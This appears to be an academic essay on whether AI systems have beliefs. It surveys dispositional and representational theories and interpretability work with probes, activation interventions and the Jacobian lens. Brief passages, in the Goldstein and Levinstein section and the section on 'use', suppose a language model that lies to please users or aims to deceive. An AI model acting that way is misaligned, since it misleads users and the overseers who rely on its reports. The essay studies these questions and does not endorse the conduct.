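Gilbert Ryle gave this view its best-known form in his 1949 book *The Concept of Mind*. His example is a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She skates warily, warns other people, disagrees with anyone who calls the ice safe, and shudders at the thought of an accident. For Ryle, to say that she has this belief is to say that she does such things, or would if the occasion arose, not that a hidden item produces her behaviour. He also noticed that some dispositions have many manifestations. A hard stone resists a knife, makes a sharp sound when it hits the floor, and hurts a bare foot. Belief is more like hardness in this respect than like solubility, which shows itself mainly in dissolving.

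The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives two standard objections to defining belief by outward behaviour. The first, from Roderick Chisholm, is that someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes the umbrella will keep her dry and wants to stay dry. So we can't say what a belief makes people do without mentioning their other beliefs and desires. The second is that people can hide what they believe. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong probably behaved like someone who approved of them.

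Most philosophers who still favor the view have therefore loosened it. They freely refer to other mental states in describing the dispositions, and they include private reactions such as surprise and silent disapproval. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this tends to say so if asked, refuses to wear them, feels revolted at the sight of them, and thinks less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair. These tendencies hold only other things being equal, since she may keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists in being outgoing, and someone with a very different brain could be just as extraverted. Curry (2018), in *How Beliefs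 Are Like Colors*, also defines belief as a pattern of acting, reacting, thinking and feeling, but adds that somebody who attributes beliefs must identify the pattern with taking the world to be a certain way.

Schwitzgebel argues mainly from what we use the word "belief" for. Suppose Trina and Jordan both have every disposition that goes with finding plaid dungarees hideous, but Jordan's internal workings are nothing like ours. If we say that only Trina believes the dungarees are hideous, we need another word for what she and Jordan have in common, and that word will be more useful. We ask about beliefs because we want to know what people will do, feel and conclude, and Trina and Jordan don't differ in those respects. An engineer may well care about the workings, because they help her predict what a system will do in untested situations. Schwitzgebel can agree, since he would treat the workings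 as evidence of the dispositions.

### What one response cannot show

A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a system has dispositions even when it is idle, but a single response seldom shows which ones. The table compares three filters, one that responds to the word "prize", one that responds to exclamation marks, and one that responds to nothing.

| Message | Responds to "prize" | Responds to "!" | Constant |
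|---|---|---|---|
| "You have won a prize!" | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| "The prize committee meets on Monday." | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| "Happy birthday!" | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Only the bottom two rows distinguish the filters, since all of them respond the same way in the top row. Further messages might still show that the filter in the "prize" column actually responds to any word beginning with "pri".

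If belief is a pattern of dispositions, the candidate believer in a classifier is the trained system, and a list of activations is the wrong kind of thing to be a belief. The filter tends to respond differently to different messages, and it keeps that tendency for as long as its weights stay the same. The sum of 1.61 that it computes for a message with "prize" has no such tendency, because it can only lead to an output of 0.83, and a different message would produce a different sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a parallel point about people. On a dispositional view, a passing thought can manifest a belief but cannot be one.

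A filter that handles one message before somebody deletes it still had its dispositions, just as a glass can be fragile even if it exists only briefly. We need many occasions as evidence of a disposition, but they don't all have to happen for the filter to have it. Schwitzgebel requires the dispositions to be fairly stable, so he would not credit anyone with a belief that came and went in an instant. But he does not require a particular history. If an engineer typed in the values 3.49 and −1.88 by hand, the resulting filter would be as good a candidate for having beliefs as the one that learned them from thousands of messages.

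### Interpretation and the thermostat

Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson also start from patterns of behaviour, but they ask whether an observer could make sense of the pattern by attributing beliefs. Dennett describes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can apply the laws of physics, as when we work out a diver's path through the air. We can assume that something will work as designed, as when we expect a jogger's pulse to rise on a hill. Or we can take what he calls the intentional stance, where we attribute beliefs and desires to a system and predict that it will act rationally on them. If Heddy boards up her windows, buys tinned food and telephones her family, we can see what these actions have in common by attributing to her the belief that a hurricane is coming, but not by applying physics. For Dennett, having a belief is just behaving in a way that the intentional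 stance predicts well when the other methods do badly.

Davidson imagines meeting a being whose language we don't know and working out from its behaviour what its words mean. He thinks we could succeed only by attributing beliefs and desires that make sense of what it says, and that any being we could interpret this way has beliefs. Davidson and Dennett both accept that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes fit equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the way the equator is. "Kenya lies on the equator" is true and informative even though there is no physical line on the ground.

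In a 1979 paper on ascribing mental qualities to machines, the computer scientist John McCarthy applied this kind of thinking to a thermostat. He proposed that it has three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. He held that attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. We can understand thermostats without mentioning beliefs, but he thought simple cases would help us work out definitions for complicated ones.

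Dennett pointed out that the thermostat's switch could also control the level of water in a tank, so very little about the device ties its states to temperature. If we add more sensors and more ways of acting on the room, fewer other jobs will fit it, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about the room. The spam filter has the same problem, because nothing in it makes 0.83 a probability of spam rather than of something else. The same numbers would give the probability that a patient with a fever has flu, in a clinic where a fifth of patients have flu, 40% of those with flu have a fever, and 2% of the others do.

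### One kind of response and many

If the spam filter believes anything, it does so only in McCarthy's sense. Its only response is a number that can take two values, and we can predict that number completely from the filter's design, so the intentional stance adds nothing. The filter also has almost none of the dispositions that go with believing that "prize" is a sign of spam. A person with that belief would mention it if asked, use it when writing a warning to colleagues, and be surprised to learn that most messages with the word were innocent.

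An image classifier can label an enormous range of photographs. No one could predict its output from its millions of weights without a computer, but the prediction that it will label a picture correctly is right most of the time. This success may support only the design stance, not the intentional stance, because engineers trained the classifier to label pictures correctly. Researchers can also often make the prediction fail by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier labels a school bus as an ostrich. Someone who believed that the picture showed a bus wouldn't change her mind for such a reason. The classifier also can't do anything about a bus except label it, so it can't avoid the bus, ask where it is going or conclude that there must be a driver.

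A language model can do something like the last two, because it can use the same information in answering questions, writing stories, correcting mistakes and planning journeys. Schwitzgebel suggests the term "belief\*", with an asterisk, for a system that has the right behavioural dispositions, whether or not it is conscious. A model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it

- consistently says so when someone asks directly;
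- often says things that fit with it when it is relevant to another question;
- rarely denies it, denies what obviously follows from it, or claims not to know;
- draws conclusions from it together with its other beliefs\*, when those matter to what it is writing;
- keeps these dispositions unless it receives new evidence to the contrary.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, with atomic number 27, then correctly listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally answered cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. He concluded that these models had no beliefs\* on such subjects, but that they did well enough on common knowledge, such as the capital of France. Developers have since replaced both models, so his examples are weak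 evidence about the models of late 2026, but his method can be applied to any of them, one proposition at a time.

Schwitzgebel makes the same point with a robot that assists nurses. Suppose somebody moves the pills while the robot is out of the room. If it goes back to the old drawer, tells a nurse that the pills are supposed to be there, and starts to search, people will find it hard not to say that it thought the pills were in the drawer. In his view, people will eventually drop the asterisk, and the meaning of "belief" will have changed.

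As he now uses the word "belief", consciousness is a large part of the pattern it describes. A system with all the behaviour and no experience would therefore be an in-between case, fitting one important part of the pattern but not another. People can be in-between cases too. Someone with Capgras delusion insists that an impostor has replaced his wife, but may go on living with the "impostor" and make little effort to find his wife. A small child may say "Daddy is a doctor" long before she understands what doctors do, and there is no particular day on which she starts to believe it. Once we have described which dispositions are present and which are missing in these cases, there is no further fact to discover.

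How confident a believer is and how fully something counts as a believer are different questions. A woman who thinks rain is 50% likely can have the whole pattern for being unsure about rain. She packs both an umbrella and sun cream, and she says "maybe" when asked. The man with Capgras delusion may be completely certain and still have only part of the pattern for believing what he says. A classifier's output, such as the filter's 0.83, could bear only on confidence, not on this kind of in-betweenness.

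### Agents and conversations

It is less obvious that a language model acts than that it answers questions. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that producing text can be enough to count as acting, since we would credit a person who lived entirely through text with beliefs and desires. They cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An earlier ChatGPT model tended to make more generous offers as the proposer when it had already played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein find stronger evidence in coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other software. These agents break a task into parts, write code, run tests and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to explain this behavior by what an agent believes about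 the code and wants to achieve.

They also give several reasons for doubt. The user supplies the agent's goals, a new session normally starts with no memory of the last one, and what looks like a single set of goals may be a patchwork of tendencies from different stages of training. They regard instability as the most serious threat, because a slight change in a question's wording can change the answer, which makes it hard to see the answers as serving one goal.

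One of Goldstein and Levinstein's replies is that each session produces a different agent, so an agent that writes poetry on Monday and one that plays chess on Tuesday need not share any beliefs. Another is that a model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people because it sometimes lies. This second reply is hard to test by behaviour alone. If we may treat every inconsistent answer as a lie, no series of answers could show that a model has no beliefs. We would need independent evidence of what it believes when it lies, and a view based on behaviour has trouble providing that. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, which seems right for the evidence they discuss.

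In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Dennett and Davidson define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new word, and takes no position on whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

He also attributes the quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. This improves on the claim that the believer is simply the trained system. Suppose Anna tells a language model that she is allergic to nuts. For the rest of that conversation it leaves nuts out of every recipe, while the same weights recommend walnut cake in someone else's conversation. The disposition to leave out nuts therefore belongs to the weights together with the text of her conversation, not to the weights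 alone, and it lasts from one forward pass to the next. By contrast, the disposition to say that Paris is the capital of France is present in nearly every conversation, because it depends on the weights. Whether the believer is the virtual entity or the trained system, it lasts longer than any one set of activations.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA would qualify too. This 1960s program turned users' statements into questions, so we could say that it quasi-desired to know more about them. Congdon feels that ELIZA differs from a language model in more than degree, and thinks we must eventually decide which systems have actual beliefs. Chalmers could answer that the interpretation of ELIZA soon fails, because something that wanted to know more about a user would remember what she had already told it and follow it up, while ELIZA mostly reacted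 to keywords. But that is a difference of degree, so it wouldn't satisfy Congdon. The prefix "quasi-" was meant to leave open which systems have actual beliefs.

### Output probabilities as credences

A classifier's output looks like a credence, or degree of belief, and one might count it as one if the classifier is well calibrated. Engineers check calibration by grouping the outputs and comparing the predicted probability in each group with the actual frequency. Suppose a spam filter gives 100 messages a probability of 0.90 and 80 of them turn out to be spam, and it gives another 100 a probability of 0.30 and 26 are spam. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.04, and their average, 0.07, is the expected calibration error.

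Language models can do well or badly on such tests, depending on their training and on what we measure. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely before the training that turned it into a chat assistant, and less closely afterwards. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, instead measures the confidence that models state in words. GPT-4o, by then an older model, got about 3% of the answers right. Its calibration error was about 90 percentage points, on a measure that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it must usually have said it was nearly certain. A language model therefore has at least two candidate credences, the probability it computes for an answer and the confidence it states, and these can differ.

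Calibration isn't necessary for having credences, because overconfident people have them. It isn't sufficient either. A filter that ignores its input and gives every message a 0.20 probability of being spam is perfectly calibrated if a fifth of the mail is spam. An engineer can also calibrate the filter with the gaps of 0.10 and 0.04 by adding a program that replaces its outputs of 0.90 with 0.80 and 0.30 with 0.26. If calibration turned outputs into degrees of belief, these two substitutions would give the filter credences without changing anything in the network.

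A credence also has to affect what its owner does. Philosophers often measure it by betting. Someone with a credence of 0.75 that a restaurant is open should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is. The spam filter isn't disposed to bet at all. It sorts mail at a threshold of 0.5, but that doesn't express a credence of 0.83, since it treats 0.51 and 0.83 alike. We could connect the filter to a program that buys every bet on spam priced below the filter's output. Together they would have one of the dispositions that go with a credence of 0.83, but a person with that credence would also hesitate, look for more evidence and say that she was fairly sure.

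Language models raise a further problem because they output probabilities of tokens, not of propositions. Suppose that after "The capital of France is", a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 and "the" a probability of 0.12. The 0.12 may only reflect that some writers continue with "the city of Paris". Asking a yes-or-no question can reduce this problem, but the probability of "yes" can depend on how we phrase the question.

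These points are relevant to what Ma and Valton call "predictive beliefs", such as that a patient has a 75% chance of having a disease or that an applicant is very likely to default on a loan. Ma and Valton consider these among the most clearly belief-like states in AI, because a system that has them is usually disposed to act accordingly, for example by refusing the loan. This is plausible where one system both calculates the risk and makes the decision, although its range of actions is still narrow. It is less plausible for another of their examples, COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. COMPAS gave one defendant, Brisha Borden, a score of 8. If a judge reads that score and gives her a longer sentence, the judge, not COMPAS, acts as if she were dangerous.

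### Beliefs for a sorting routine

If a thermostat can have beliefs, it is hard to rule out beliefs in other simple systems. A routine that sorts 8, 5 and 6 into 5, 6, 8 acts as if it believed that 5 is less than 6. Many people take this as proof that the dispositional view is wrong.

One researcher accepts such ascriptions on purpose. Paul Christiano, in *Towards formalizing universality*, wants to say when a question-answering system is better informed than any simpler computation, so he needs a way to say what the simpler computation "believes". He lists several:

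- Put questions to the computation and take its answers as its beliefs, or work out which beliefs would explain them.
- Assume that it is trying to achieve something and ask which beliefs would make its behaviour sensible. A chess program that gives up a pawn to gain time may "believe" that the time is worth more.
- Ask how its output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime, then it "knows" that the number is prime.
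- Apply any of these methods to a part of the computation, or to its behaviour under particular conditions, such as when it answers in Spanish.

Christiano doubts that even people have a uniquely correct set of beliefs, and he doesn't claim that any method finds what a computation really believes. He suggests, for example, that an image classifier may "believe" that a picture contains a curve typical of pictures labelled "dog". His only restriction is that the method used to ascribe beliefs must not do the hard work itself. Ascribing beliefs this freely is harmless for his purpose, because he wants a question-answering system that does better than every set of beliefs anyone could reasonably ascribe, but it would be much more of a problem in a theory of what belief is.

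Such a theory can exclude the sorting routine, or nearly exclude it, because the routine's behaviour doesn't favour one interpretation. We can say it believes 5 is less than 6 and wants the smaller numbers first, or equally well that it believes 6 is less than 5 and wants the larger numbers first. With people, other behaviour usually decides between such interpretations. If a man puts 5 before 6, we can ask him which he would rather have in dollars. The routine only sorts, so the choice stays arbitrary.

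Dennett would add that we can predict the routine from its design. But he didn't think belief depends on our ignorance, so on his view a language model wouldn't lose any beliefs it had if somebody learned to predict it from its weights. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker from physics alone. They would foresee each movement involved in placing an order, but they would miss a real pattern, since the same order could have been placed through many other movements. A language model has patterns of this kind, because it can convey that Paris is the capital of France in many different sentences. The sorting routine has hardly any, so we lose nothing by describing it as a program that sorts numbers.

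### Block's lookup table

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that would pass every test of conversation. Suppose a team of programmers writes down every sensible typed conversation up to a certain length. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with exactly the words exchanged so far and types its next line. Block thought that all the intelligence in these conversations belonged to the programmers, and that the machine had no more of it than a toaster. If he is right, and the same goes for belief, then no set of dispositions to say things is enough for belief.

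Nobody could build the machine. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and conversations of only 100 words, there are 10^300 possible strings. If only one in a billion billion made sense, 10^282 would remain, far more than the 10^80 or so atoms in the observable universe. So a system that converses well on any subject isn't using such a table, and its conversation is good evidence that something more interesting is going on inside it. But Block's argument is about what belief consists in, so the machine only has to be conceivable. Schwitzgebel can't object to this, because he says himself that on a purely behavioural view a figure of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it always acted and reacted as a believer does, although he assumes no such figure is physically possible.

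He can avoid the problem differently, because he thinks belief involves conscious experience. If the machine has none, it is at most an in-between case of belief. This protects his account of belief, but not his account of belief\*, which requires only behaviour and whatever internal states we can define through behaviour. By that standard, the machine has as many beliefs\* as the people it imitates. He can accept this by saying that belief\* is only a convenient term for predicting what a system will do, and that we could predict the machine's behaviour very well by attributing beliefs\* to it.

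The machine is a harder case for someone who thinks that real belief is only a matter of behaviour. She can say that its table would run out if the conversation got too long, but human lives are finite too. She can also accept that the machine has beliefs and say that our intuition to the contrary is unreliable, because we picture a large filing cabinet rather than something many times bigger than the universe. That is a fair point about the intuition, but it gives no reason to think that the machine believes anything.

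The spam filter raises the same problem on a small scale, because the two-row table gives the same outputs as the trained unit. Christiano makes the related observation in his post that we may have reason to trust a program that works out an answer but not one that has the answer written into it, even when both are right. The difference matters most for questions whose answers nobody has checked. Anyone who thinks it also matters to belief has to say which internal facts about a system make the difference.

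## The case that belief is an internal representation the system uses

According to representationalism about belief, a woman believes that the streets are wet if something inside her represents them as wet and plays the role of a belief. That role is roughly to arise from evidence, combine with other beliefs in reasoning, and combine with desires to produce action. A desire can have the same content but plays a different role. A farmer who wants rain and a tourist who believes that it's raining both represent rain, but only the tourist's representation would lead someone to put up an umbrella.

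This gives representationalists a reason to deny that Block's machine has beliefs. Its table contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" in a vast number of recorded conversations, but the machine uses each copy only to supply the next line of one conversation. It can't use any copy to answer a different question, so none functions as a belief. The view has more trouble with beliefs that nobody has ever put into words. Most people would say they believe no elephant has been prime minister of Canada, although they had never considered it. Representationalists can call such beliefs tacit, meaning that a person could easily derive them from what she does represent.

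Looking inside a system matters most when its behaviour is poor evidence. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, recalls Clever Hans, a horse that tapped his hoof fourteen times when someone asked for 7 × 2. Hans couldn't multiply. He had learned to read small signals that his handler and the crowd gave unintentionally. When a child solves a problem, we can assume she does it roughly as adults do, because her brain is like theirs. We can't assume this about a language model, so Grzankowski wants researchers to find out how it produces its answers. His subject is intelligence and understanding, but the argument applies equally to belief. However, experimenters exposed Hans through his behaviour alone, by asking him questions when nobody he could see knew the answer. The story therefore supports harder behavioural tests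 more than it supports representationalism.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model for a more practical reason. Bets can reveal a person's credences, but a language model can't spend its winnings and may not want them. Researchers can, however, read and change any number inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or assigns them a degree of confidence, and helps determine what the model writes.

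Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument that a model can't have such a mechanism because its training rewarded only predicting text, but they don't claim that any model has one. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and people still keep track of the truth about many things because it helps them reproduce. Keeping track of the truth might also help a model predict text.

### What a probe can find

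The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes another network's activations as input. To train a probe for truth, researchers collect sentences they know to be true or false, run each one through the language model, and record the activations at one layer, for instance at the last token. The simplest probe is a sigmoid unit like the spam filter, with one weight for each recorded activation. Training adjusts the probe's weights and bias but leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on activations from new sentences.

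Suppose each record had two numbers instead of thousands. Two true sentences gave (2, 1) and (3, −1), and two false ones gave (−2, 1) and (−3, −1). The first number is positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones, while the second doesn't distinguish them, so a probe with weights of 1 and 0 separates them perfectly. On a graph, the true sentences lie to the right of the false ones, so researchers would call "rightwards" a candidate truth direction.

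A successful probe shows that the activations carry information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose we give the spam filter a second input, which is 1 when a message contains an exclamation mark, and set its weight to 0. A probe could detect exclamation marks perfectly, but if we change that input from 1 to 0 for "You have won a prize!", the output stays at 0.83. If we instead change the input for "prize" from 1 to 0, the output drops to 0.13. Researchers call this kind of test, in which they change an activation and watch the output, an intervention.

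A probe can also succeed by learning to classify the sentences itself. A big enough classifier could learn to pick out many true sentences from their letters alone, but nobody would say that the letters mark those sentences as true. This is one reason to keep probes simple.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects these methods with two older ideas about representation. The first is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. For example, a cell in the visual system represents an edge because it fires when there is an edge. The second is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. Chalmers reports that the first idea works well for perception and the second for abstract concepts such as addition, and that philosophers increasingly combine them. Probes test whether a state carries information and interventions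 test whether the system uses it, so a state that passes only one test is a weak candidate for a belief.

### Accuracy and coherence

Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to varying degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of the representation as a belief.

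Accuracy means that the decoded values are mostly right on subjects that the model's training should have covered. Beliefs should help explain why language models do so well, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. A test needs sentences whose truth is settled and whose subject probably appeared in the training data, such as "Penguins can fly" rather than "Humans have free will." A representation fails if its values are no higher for true sentences than for false ones.

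A probe can score well without detecting truth, because other properties often correlate with truth in the test sentences. In an early study, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on true and false sentences and reached high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the sentences contained "not". When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance. This happened even when they also trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had learned something that correlates with truth in sentences without "not", perhaps that "Paris" and "capital of France" often occur together.

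Accuracy is also more convincing as a way of finding beliefs than as a requirement for having them, since a girl whose teachers lied to her about geography still has beliefs about geography. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that whoever controls what a model reads could fill it with reasonable but false beliefs. They still prefer accuracy to reasonableness because it is easier to test and because true beliefs lead to success, which makes sense as a starting point.

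Coherence means that the values a probe gives to related sentences fit together. If it gives "Paris is in France" a value of 0.90, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.10, and "Paris is in France and Proust was French" no more than 0.90. Two sentences that mean the same thing, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should get the same value. Otherwise we couldn't tell which value to treat as the model's belief. A tester can check coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an odd or an even number of stars, but the probabilities for odd and even should add up to 1.

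Coherence is too weak a test for belief, however. A probe could pass most tests for coherence by finding what is true in a carefully written novel, or what most people in the West believe. Burns and colleagues (2022) trained probes mainly for coherence, and Herrmann and Levinstein found that these probes also failed on sentences reworded with negations.

### Uniformity and use

Uniformity means that the model marks truth in the same way whatever a sentence is about. Herrmann and Levinstein want this mainly for practical reasons, since a probe would be most valuable for questions whose answers we don't know. In the two-number example, suppose the first four sentences were about cities. True sentences about arithmetic might give (1, 2) and (−1, 3), and false ones (1, −2) and (−1, −3). The direction from false to true would then be upwards for arithmetic instead of rightwards, and the probe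 trained on cities would get only half of the arithmetic sentences right. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found signs of this in real models. The direction seemed to differ even between statements about cities with and without "not".

A lack of uniformity would make beliefs harder to find, but it wouldn't show that there were none. If people turned out to store arithmetic in one part of the brain and facts about their friends in another, we wouldn't conclude that they lacked beliefs about one or the other. Herrmann and Levinstein partly accept this. They say a model that tracks truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though no single belief-like representation, and that better tools might reveal order in what now looks piecemeal.

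A model uses a representation if it tends to rely on that representation as it would on a belief when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that reads that it is raining and chooses to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now chooses the newspaper, it was probably using that activation. The exclamation-mark input in the spam filter would fail this condition.

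Marks and Tegmark carried out a simpler intervention on real models. They asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, shifted its activations along a candidate truth direction, and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" with those from an unaltered run. If the answers get systematically worse, the model probably uses that direction to tell truth from falsehood. But this tests only one use of the direction, and Herrmann and Levinstein admit that no general test exists. Nobody knows how, overall, a model turns its beliefs, if it has any, into text. A model that aimed to deceive would benefit from true beliefs just as an honest one would, but it would write very different things.

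The spam filter's sum of 1.61 is accurate and determines the output. It also implies a probability of 0.17 for "this message is not spam". But the filter has no value for "this message is spam and comes from my bank", and it covers only one subject, so we can't test it for uniformity. An image classifier uses its activations for wheels to label buses, but it can't use them to represent that something has no wheels and is a boat. Language models are much better candidates for having beliefs, because we can give them any sentence.

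### Swapping Spanish for French

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, carried out much more detailed interventions, mostly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for representations that the model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations would affect the score of every token the model might produce then or later, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This gave them one direction for each token. An activation that points strongly along the "rugby" direction would, in an average text, make the model more likely to output "rugby" at some point, even if it doesn't do so in this one. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the table of derivatives it uses.

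They then swapped an activation's values along pairs of directions. If an activation measures 5 along "soccer" and 1 along "rugby", the swap changes these to 1 and 5 and leaves everything else alone. Asked to think of a sport and then name it, the model answered "Soccer" without the swap and "Rugby" with it.

The experiment that bears most closely on belief used eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. The researchers asked about each passage and swapped the direction for its language with that of another language. For a Spanish passage with French swapped in, the results were:

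| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language halfway | Yes (correct) | Yes (correct) |

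Across the eight passages, answers to the first four kinds of question changed to match the swap in almost every trial, while results on the last two tasks hardly changed. One representation therefore affected several different answers, each in the way a belief about the passage's language should. This is much closer to how a belief functions than changing a single answer from "True" to "False".

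Swaps worked less reliably with a wider range of concepts. In one test, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and made similar swaps with months, animals and number words. The answer matching the new concept became the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

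The study also shows that much of what a probe might read has little effect on a given task. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activations for a concept when they asked it to talk about that concept, then split them into two parts. The first, made up of a few lens directions, accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and the second was the remainder. They then repeated the experiment in which the model thinks of an item and names it, giving both parts the same strength. Swapping the lens part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

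Even the successful swaps don't show that the model believes anything, because the lens finds words, not sentences. It has a direction for "Spanish" but none for "this passage is in Spanish", and it doesn't mark any sentence as true. In another experiment, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the lens's top-ranked word in several layers, though no claim about oranges was involved. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this kind of content with an image that pops into someone's head, and people can picture an orange without believing that there is one in the room.

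The lens also misses information that guides the model in other ways. The researchers gave the model passages with lines of a fixed width. When the model continued them, it broke the lines in about the right places, although no numbers appeared in the lens and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties made no difference. When they asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. So the model can use a line's length without having it ready to put into words. If some of its beliefs work like this, the lens won't find them. The lens also can't find concepts that take more than one token to name unless researchers extend the method.

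### From concepts to propositions

Chalmers wants researchers to move from identifying concepts to explaining a system by its attitudes to propositions, which he calls propositional interpretability. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers would also need to identify the model's attitude to the proposition, because it could represent "some group is often refused loans" as a fact or as a goal.

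Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that records a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, then a judgment with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. The idea comes from David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how we could work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. We will never have all those facts about a person, but we have nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network. Chalmers still expects the project to take decades.

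Chalmers also allows "generalized" attitudes, to avoid arguing about whether machines have minds. A thermostat could represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim at 70, even if it has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. As with his quasi-beliefs, he leaves open which generalized attitudes, if any, are beliefs.

Some of Chalmers's evidence comes from a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Probes could read from its activations which squares held black discs and which white. When the researchers changed the activations to match a white disc on e4 instead of a black one, the network's predicted moves fit the altered board better. Chalmers concludes that the network has an attitude to propositions about the board.

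In the draft paper *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Tsvetkov doubts this. The network might represent "e4" and "white" separately, and the probe might combine them. An intervention shows that the network uses the information, but not that it has combined the concepts into a proposition.

Chalmers also cites work by Feng and colleagues (2024) on how models represent which concepts belong together. When a model reads that Bob lives in Peru and Alice lives in Laos, its activations for "Bob" and "Peru" share one component, and those for "Alice" and "Laos" share a different one. Tsvetkov compares this with giving two files the same folder label, which doesn't merge them into one file. She wants evidence of a single structure that contains Bob, Peru and the relation "lives in".

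That seems to ask for too much. A shop's database may keep customers' names in one table and their countries in another, with a customer number in both. It still records where Bob lives, because its programs follow the number from one table to the other. Similarly, tags could be enough if the network's later layers follow them. Tsvetkov's point about the relation is stronger, since a shared tag connects Bob with Peru but doesn't show whether he lives there or was born there. A database shows this with a column heading, and the network would need something other than the tags to do the same.

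### Which attitude, and how many

Even if a network encodes propositions, we still have to work out which attitude it has to each of them. In the simplest case, each attitude would have its own direction. Belief would have a truth direction, and the desire not to help with a request would have the "refusal direction" that researchers have found in chat models. Tsvetkov objects that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting directions overlap. Suppose the direction for believing that Alice admires Bob is at 60 degrees to the direction for wanting to visit Peru. An activation of strength 1 along the first also measures 0.5 along the second, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. From that 0.5 alone, we can't tell whether the network weakly wants to visit Peru or strongly believes that Alice admires Bob.

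When thousands of directions overlap, the same activation fits a huge number of interpretations. Tsvetkov argues that this problem is worse for propositions than for concepts, because it affects the concepts, how they combine, and the attitude toward the resulting proposition. Training another network to separate overlapping activations into distinct features helps with the concepts but doesn't show which of them the model has combined. Work on refusal also suggests that several independent directions contribute to it, so the relationship between attitudes and directions may be many-to-many.

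Overlap is less of a problem when researchers can intervene. If a change along one direction alters a model's outputs about Alice and Bob but never its outputs about travel, that is some reason to prefer the first interpretation. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a similar common-sense method for naming attitudes, in which researchers list what beliefs, desires and intentions typically do and see which list a representation fits. The paper argues that "ecological worries" undermine this method even in standard cases. One reason for caution is that an intervention can put a network into a condition that never arises in normal use, so a representation's effects in the test may differ from its usual ones.

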